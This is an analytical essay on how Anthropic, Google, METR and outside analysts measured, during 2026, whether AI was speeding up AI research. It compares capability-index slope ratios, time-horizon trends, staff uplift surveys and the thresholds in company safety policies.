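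A fixed threshold avoids the second requirement. The LessWrong post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months, roughly how long a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. The past rate of progress would affect only the forecast of when this will happen. The post's forecast is roughly two years, with the time horizon doubling every three and a half months.

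But METR's current tasks are too short to measure a two-month horizon reliably, and fixed tests have quickly become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own, because it no longer thought the levels it had first considered would require stronger safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed so often. By early 2026, its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so it turned to the employee survey. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 hours, well past the two-to-eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's old checkpoint, yet Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job.

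Davidson's proposal uses both kinds of threshold, and either can trigger a pause. This makes a company less likely to miss a dangerous acceleration because of a faulty baseline, since the task test does not use the past rate. It would also cause more false alarms. Davidson accepts that a company might pause, find that a model doesn't speed up research much, and carry on under closer monitoring.

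## Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint, April 2026

Anthropic first published a measurement of its own rate of progress on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the ratio of the recent rate to an earlier one as between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the trend is split. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling caused by automated research, and the choice of breakpoint determined whether the rate had doubled at all. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It kept Mythos Preview off general release because of the model's hacking skills and gave access only to organisations that maintain important software.

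### Building the index and fitting the lines

Anthropic calculates the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, by adding its own test results to Epoch AI's program for calculating the ECI. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits all the data together, but few models have results on both public and internal benchmarks. The public and internal results are therefore only weakly linked, and an AECI score is not directly comparable with an ECI score.

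The trend includes only Anthropic's models. The company tests each model at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, and uses the setting with the highest AECI. It then keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier one. It picks a breakpoint, fits a line to the scores on each side and calculates the ratio of the two slopes.

Instead of searching for the best-fitting breakpoint, as Epoch AI had done, Anthropic used each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview.

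| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

An alarm set at a ratio of 2 would go off with the latest breakpoint but not with the middle one, and the earliest gives a ratio right at the limit. The two lower ratios barely differ. Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 changes each slope by less than one point a year.

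The latest breakpoint, at Opus 4.6, gives an extreme ratio because only Mythos Preview comes after it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview, and a slope of 67.4 points a year is a rise of about 11 points in that time. No other model can offset an error in Mythos Preview's score. If its true score were 3 points lower, the later slope would fall to about 49 points a year and the ratio to 3.1. With the break at Sonnet 4.5, three models follow over six months, so the same correction would lower the ratio only from 2.0 to about 1.7.

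The date matters too. Had Anthropic announced the same model 30 days later, the ratio for the latest breakpoint would have been about 2.9.

### How uncertain the score is

Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its data are below Mythos Preview's level, so an error of 3 points is realistic. On the S-shaped curve that the index uses, going from 95% to 97% represents more than six times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 52%. When a score is near the top of a benchmark, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore shift the estimate a lot.

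The next model, Opus 4.7, had the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation, reports a score of 155.1 with a 95% interval from 152.3 to 159.0. That interval is almost 7 points wide, or about half a year of progress at the earlier rate.

Even this may be too narrow. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their scores tend to agree. If the index were a simple average, its scores would vary only half as much across these refits as they would across entirely new sets of tests. If the same is true of AECI, the standard error for a model like Opus 4.7 is about 3.4 points, twice the 1.7 that its interval implies.

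Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the bend remained. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Removing a family of benchmarks, such as coding, can show whether that family produces the whole bend, but it can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since it used the ones it already tracks, and another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

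Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. This is a good test for false alarms, and it avoids hindsight from later benchmarks. But Anthropic does not give the ratios for the earlier releases, and there were few to test. The trend had eight models up to Opus 4.6, and a line needs at least two, which leaves six releases at most. Even with no false alarms in six trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. Ho and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 38% for a similar alarm.

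### Anthropic's reasons for ruling out AI as the cause

Anthropic uses the slope ratio as a first screen. It reasons that if progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up, and that if progress has sped up, the cause needs investigating. The first inference fails if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, but the second applied here because Mythos Preview showed a bend. Anthropic therefore had to explain the bend, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

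The most direct reason is that people made the advances behind the gains Anthropic could identify. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. It keeps the details secret and admits that it can support this reason less well in public than the others, although it told outside reviewers more. Interviews about particular advances can also miss small contributions across many projects. If AI had made every experiment a little quicker to set up, nobody would have named it as the source of any one discovery.

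Anthropic also followed up early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind; sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is useful evidence against a few spectacular breakthroughs. But checking only large claims can only lower the estimate of the model's contribution, which Anthropic partly acknowledges by mentioning selection bias.

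Anthropic's next reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview depends on how much earlier models helped to build it, so even an acceleration caused by AI would not show what Mythos Preview itself can do. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if weaker models had already sped up research substantially, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor to moderate problem with the assessment, but his logic seems right, because the timing shows which models would have caused an acceleration and gives no reason to expect a smaller one from Mythos Preview.

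The last of the four reasons is that faster staff do not produce equally faster progress, which is where Greenblatt disagrees most.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model every day, rather than on any of the four. In that use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

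### From staff productivity to progress

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The average answer was about fourfold. Because research also needs compute, the company estimates that this speeds up overall progress less than twofold. It says doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold.

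Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough. He supposes that research progress grows with the speed of the staff, S, and the compute available for experiments, K, as

research speed = S^0.55 × K^0.45

If staff worked four times as fast with the same compute, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Total progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. To double the pace of total progress, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, and staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

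Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent on staff speed and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of his formula for that range and for 0.25, the value that would make Anthropic's 40-fold figure correct.

| Exponent on staff speed | Total progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 39-fold |
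| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold |

Anthropic's figure therefore holds only if staff speed matters slightly less than it does at Greenblatt's lowest plausible value. At his highest value, the reported uplift would already have doubled progress. He also cites the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which he understands to require staff to work about eight times faster. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, and Redwood Research asks it to do so or to have outsiders review the calculation.

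It is also unclear what the employees were estimating. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift has to be as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and planning. Employees could report a fourfold gain for less than that if they were thinking of the tasks that AI speeds up most, or of work they would not have bothered to do without it.

Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, voluntary Slack poll with 130 responses. It asked how much more people had produced in the past week on core team projects, with options from no uplift to 20-fold or more. Anthropic was highly uncertain about the number itself and considered the poll more useful for tracking changes over time. The people most interested in AI may have been the most likely to answer.

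Greenblatt's rough guess is that AI was as useful as making the staff 1.55 times as fast, which in his formula speeds up total progress by only about 18%. He therefore agrees that the pace had probably not doubled, but he rejects the argument that it would be far from doubling even if the fourfold figure were right. If he came to believe that figure, he would roughly halve his estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research, from five years to two and a half.

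### Opus 4.7 and the earlier line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. By Anthropic's estimate, Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above that line, within the normal error, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years) and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

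Whether 5.8 points is enough for an alarm depends on the standard error. Opus 4.7's published interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives a z of 3.4. The wider error of 3.4 points gives a z of 1.7, below the usual limit of 2. Uncertainty in the line would lower both z values.

The slope of 13.6 is also lower than the 15.7 Anthropic had reported nine days earlier, although both lines end at a break at Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not explain the change. Opus 4.7 can't have caused it by joining the line, because it did not set a record. Most likely, new test results shifted the scores of old models, as they can in the ECI. Anthropic may also have changed which models it counted, or whether it included the model at the breakpoint in the line before the break.

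The scores depend partly on which evaluations are used. For the later release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. On the smaller set, Opus 4.7's score fell from 155.1 to 154.1, and Mythos Preview's fell from about 159.6 (implied by the Opus 4.7 figures) to 158.3. The gap between the two models hardly changed.

If the two lines meet at Opus 4.6, the original slopes put Mythos Preview about 8.6 points above the earlier trend, or 6.6 months ahead of it. The revised figures reduce that lead to five months and the slope ratio from 4.28 to about 3.6.

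Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both scored below Mythos Preview, so neither directly affected the slope ratio, and Anthropic left the published ratios unchanged. Because the ratio tracks only record-setting models, a model that jumps ahead can trigger the alarm, but later models that fall back to the old trend can't cancel it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads Opus 4.7's position as evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model. If so, the extra size gave Anthropic a one-time gain, and its underlying rate of progress need not have changed. The two-line method would still show a faster rate, because it can't represent a one-time jump. If Mythos Preview gained 5.8 points at once and the best Claude models then kept improving at 13.6 points a year, the slope ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would be about 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after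 a year. A real doubling of the rate would keep the ratio near 2, so later records can distinguish the two explanations.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff got wide access to an early version only on 24 February, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so any help from Mythos Preview had little time to show up in another finished model.

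In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it called its most capable model so far and described as on the expected trendline for capabilities. That trendline almost certainly includes at least part of the April jump, because the line fitted to models up to Opus 4.6 would have reached only about 156 points by 9 June, still below Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 also scored higher than Mythos Preview on AECI, it was at least 3 points above the old line. A model could therefore match the expected trend while remaining months ahead of the line that had made Mythos Preview look unusual.

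### The public index and the hacking benchmarks

Anthropic published most AECI scores only as points on a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values that a statistical consultant read off the chart. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the scores to Epoch AI's public scale, and Mythos Preview looked closer to the trend. The conversion is doubtful because its score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, although most of the others do.

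One plausible reason the two scales disagree is that Anthropic prepares its models better for the internal tests that dominate AECI. But earlier Claude models presumably had the same advantage, which would raise the whole line and leave the jump in place. The internal tests would exaggerate the jump only if they favoured Mythos Preview more than its predecessors.

The evidence for a jump is clearer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

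The five-month lead on AECI falls well inside Mythos Preview's interval, so these figures don't show that its hacking skills jumped further than its general ability. Individual tests show a much larger gap. When Anthropic asked models to attack an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a full working attack in 70.8% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 1.2% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's low score may be partly deliberate, because Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to weaken the model's hacking skills.

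Some people reported that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes these reports partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI could not tell how far Mythos Preview had advanced at the separate skill of finding unknown flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so part of the rise may come from more searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four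 false alarms. The 2025 level is a poor baseline for judging the model because it reflects last year's search effort. A fair comparison would be to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

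## Google and Anthropic in autumn 2026: is AI speeding up its own development?

In October 2026, Google reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its AI research as a whole. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both assessments drew on a company's internal capability index, plotted against time. The companies may differ, but each conclusion also depends on how the assessors explained scores above the earlier trend.

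### Google's steady line and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's General Capability Index, which covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks, had risen by about 0.1 points a month for two years. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 3.3, which was above that trend, and each 0.1 points above it equals about a month of normal progress. Google attributed the excess to more compute and organisational investment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

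The two-year line begins around when the first reasoning models came out, so its slope probably includes much of the speed-up they brought. A further speed-up in late 2025 would have made the line steeper from the middle onward. The steady rise is therefore reasonable evidence that Google had no large acceleration before Argon.

Argon's own position is harder to interpret, because a large model that follows several small ones can land above a trend without any change in the pace of research, as Mythos Preview may have done in April. According to Artificial Analysis, Argon was Google's first proprietary model in over seven months above the Flash class, Google's smaller and cheaper line. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' separate index, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the previous larger model.

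That fits Google's explanation, but Google gave it after seeing the score. Outsiders could test the part about compute if they knew how much went into Argon and its predecessors. Organisational investment has no obvious unit, so it could be used to explain an excess of almost any size, including one that AI had caused.

In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI could contribute a lot while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if other sources of progress are weakening. Its contribution could also have grown since Google wrote the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. An index of total progress can't distinguish between these possibilities.

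### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private information than outsiders normally see. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and internal use of AI. They also held about fifteen interviews. They did not try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

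Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

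Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

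Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had a commercial interest in how the findings looked. But METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, so readers have good reason to take its overall judgement seriously, even though they can't reproduce it.

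Most of the METR team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a ratio closer to 1.3 or 3.

### The choices behind the 1.9

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the later slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

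The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out the choice of models, and that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a large gain in capability if those tasks are spread far apart on the scale, and as a small gain if they are close together. The newest models are the ones solving those tasks, so the assumption is likely to affect the later slope more than the earlier one.

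METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data are therefore compatible with a ratio near 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. In its overall judgement, METR gave more weight to the faster estimates, partly because of evidence redacted by Anthropic.

Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others could distort the comparison and 1.9 may be the better estimate.

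The public scores described earlier show how much a slow start could affect the measured acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year before late 2025 and about 22 afterwards, a ratio of 1.7. The industry's record rose 15.5 points a year after April 2024, and Anthropic's later rate is only 1.4 times that. The match with METR's figure may be a coincidence, since the scales and periods differ. But METR also recognises that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before the break, and Todd had suggested in the spring that the company might just be catching up.

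Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. These models continued along the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the slope had not changed. An analyst could still argue this from public models alone.

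METR could place an unreleased model on the chart by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Using release dates can distort the slope if the delay before release changes. For example, if that delay grows by a month over a year, twelve months of internal progress take thirteen months to reach the public, and a rate of 29 points a year looks like 27.

A jump and a lasting speed-up can also occur together. dprkay left out the mid-sized Sonnet models and fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it started ten weeks later to allow time for Mythos Preview to help with research.

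| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63 to 1.69 |

Most of these figures are above 1.3, so some acceleration at Anthropic is likely. An alarm with a limit of 2 would go off in almost none of the rows.

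### What a trend against time includes

A trend in capability over time includes the effects of everything that normally grows, such as the compute AI companies use for each generation of models, the number of researchers they employ and their spending on data. The trend is a fair baseline if these inputs keep growing at their usual rates. But if one of them grows faster, the index can rise above the trend line even when AI contributes nothing to research.

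In an invented example, a company's index normally rises 15 points a year while its training compute grows fourfold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so fourfold growth adds 10 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6 points, and the other 9 come from better methods. The next year, compute grows 16-fold and the index rises 21 points. The residual against the time trend is +6 points, so progress looks 40% faster than usual.

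A baseline that adjusts for compute predicts

10 × log₁₀ 16 + 9 = 12 + 9 = 21 points

The residual is now zero, because faster growth in compute explains the whole excess.

But suppose AI agents had rewritten the training software so that each chip did twice as many operations in the same time. Training compute is a count of operations, so the agents' work would double it. The 16-fold growth would then be the product of the usual fourfold growth, a twofold gain from the agents' software and a twofold gain from extra chips. AI would have added 10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3 points, half of the excess, yet the adjusted residual would still be zero.

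Statisticians call compute a mediator here, because part of AI's effect passes through it. Adjusting for a mediator removes that part of the effect. The company could instead adjust for the capacity of its chips, which grew only eightfold. The predicted rise would then be 9 + 9 = 18 points, and the residual of +3 would correctly measure the agents' contribution.

AI may also have helped the company obtain the extra chips, if revenue from AI coding tools paid for them. This contribution should be counted when forecasting whether AI progress will keep driving further progress, since better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next ones. It should be left out when judging whether AI has automated research.

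The adjustment also depends on how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and earlier estimates of this varied widely. The table repeats the first adjustment with three values for this. In each case, better methods account for the part of the usual 15 points that compute doesn't explain.

| Points from tenfold compute | Usual yearly gain from methods | Predicted rise with 16-fold compute | Residual |
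|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 18 | +3 |
| 10 | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 24 | −3 |

The same year can therefore be ahead of the baseline, on it or behind it.

Adjusting for compute changes the residual only if compute has grown faster or slower than usual. The adjustment would reduce the excess for Argon, which Google says was developed with more compute. It should matter less for Anthropic, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

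Outsiders had suspected otherwise. Todd pointed out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times as large and that training compute had grown at a pace that could not continue. dprkay suggests that METR may have ruled out compute only as the cause of the lasting change in slope, not as the cause of a one-time jump. The details that could settle this are not public.

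METR's statement is also about training compute, so it does not rule out growth in staff as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring. An analyst adjusting for staff would face the same difficulty as with compute. If AI lets new employees become productive sooner, part of AI's contribution will look like the effect of hiring.

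### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, the ends of METR's plausible range, the same 80% share gives 1.2 and 2.1.

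The timing complicates this account. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but the published AECI slope has been roughly steady since then. If AI's share has grown to 80%, the other factors must have weakened about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could have happened if, for example, a new training method gave a burst of progress that later faded, but AI's contribution would have had to replace it without changing the slope much.

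nostalgebraist, who split the public scores by company, proposes a simpler explanation: Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models in the industry should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

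This account seriously challenges the 80% figure because it fits the public scores without assuming any help from AI. It is weaker at explaining why the rate remains high in late 2026, because METR saw internal evidence on current research that nostalgebraist did not. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. One researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a different factor, whose name Anthropic also redacted.

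A researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff saw early signs that it might soon.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Training compute contributes part of normal progress, and in this calculation it keeps growing at its old rate. If it contributes a third, better methods have to arrive (2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 times as fast, and if it contributes half, 3 times as fast. These results match the range of about 2.5 to 3 that she considers reasonable.

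In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in research speed. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she estimates that labour must increase four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to her tenfold estimate. METR treated the polls, in which employees voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

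The 12-fold figure is far below the 40-fold uplift that Anthropic said in April would be needed to double the speed of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula from the dispute over Mythos Preview, a 12-fold uplift would make total progress 2.9 times as fast with his preferred exponent, or 1.6 times as fast with the exponent that reproduces Anthropic's 40-fold figure. METR's central figures imply 1.7 times, near the bottom of that range. Greenblatt's exponent may be too high, or employees may be overestimating how much faster they work.

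### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic had already addressed this question in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

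No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's 95% interval for AECI alone is more than forty times as wide as that difference. A company that must report which side of a threshold it is on will give a definite answer even when the values are this close, but the answer will carry very little information.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, apparently meaning the doubling in Anthropic's policy. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it also accepted that the risk was low, but only because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations.

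By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. In the document it filed before selling shares, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy.

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. The July policy compares progress with the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI, and with the rate expected now without such help. METR's estimated ratio of about 2 is relevant to the first comparison. But if March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic, the fastest extended rate could be higher than the average METR used, which would make the ratio lower.

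By METR's central figures, progress is 1.7 times as fast as expected without AI, which is short of a doubling. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. The ratio could be above 1.7 if research was getting harder and progress without AI would have slowed. The policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the threshold before either measured ratio reaches 2.

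Anthropic's "may imminently meet" and METR's "plausible" therefore both seem defensible on the published numbers. Cotra draws a firmer conclusion, giving more weight to the comparison with past progress and requiring only that automated research plausibly explains the speed-up.

### METR's November update on public models

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They added more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon does not by itself indicate a new acceleration. Progress at Anthropic could still have sped up, because the update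 covers public models from several companies and the recent doubling time of about four months already reflects the speed-up of 2024.

An independent check suggests that this growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, which the original analysis had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as the typical difference between people.

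That kind of error does not affect the doubling time because it shifts the time horizons of old and new models by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the time horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

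Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is part of AI research, and its staff found none of the results useful. The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is for well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to how fast models are improving at work that requires judgement.
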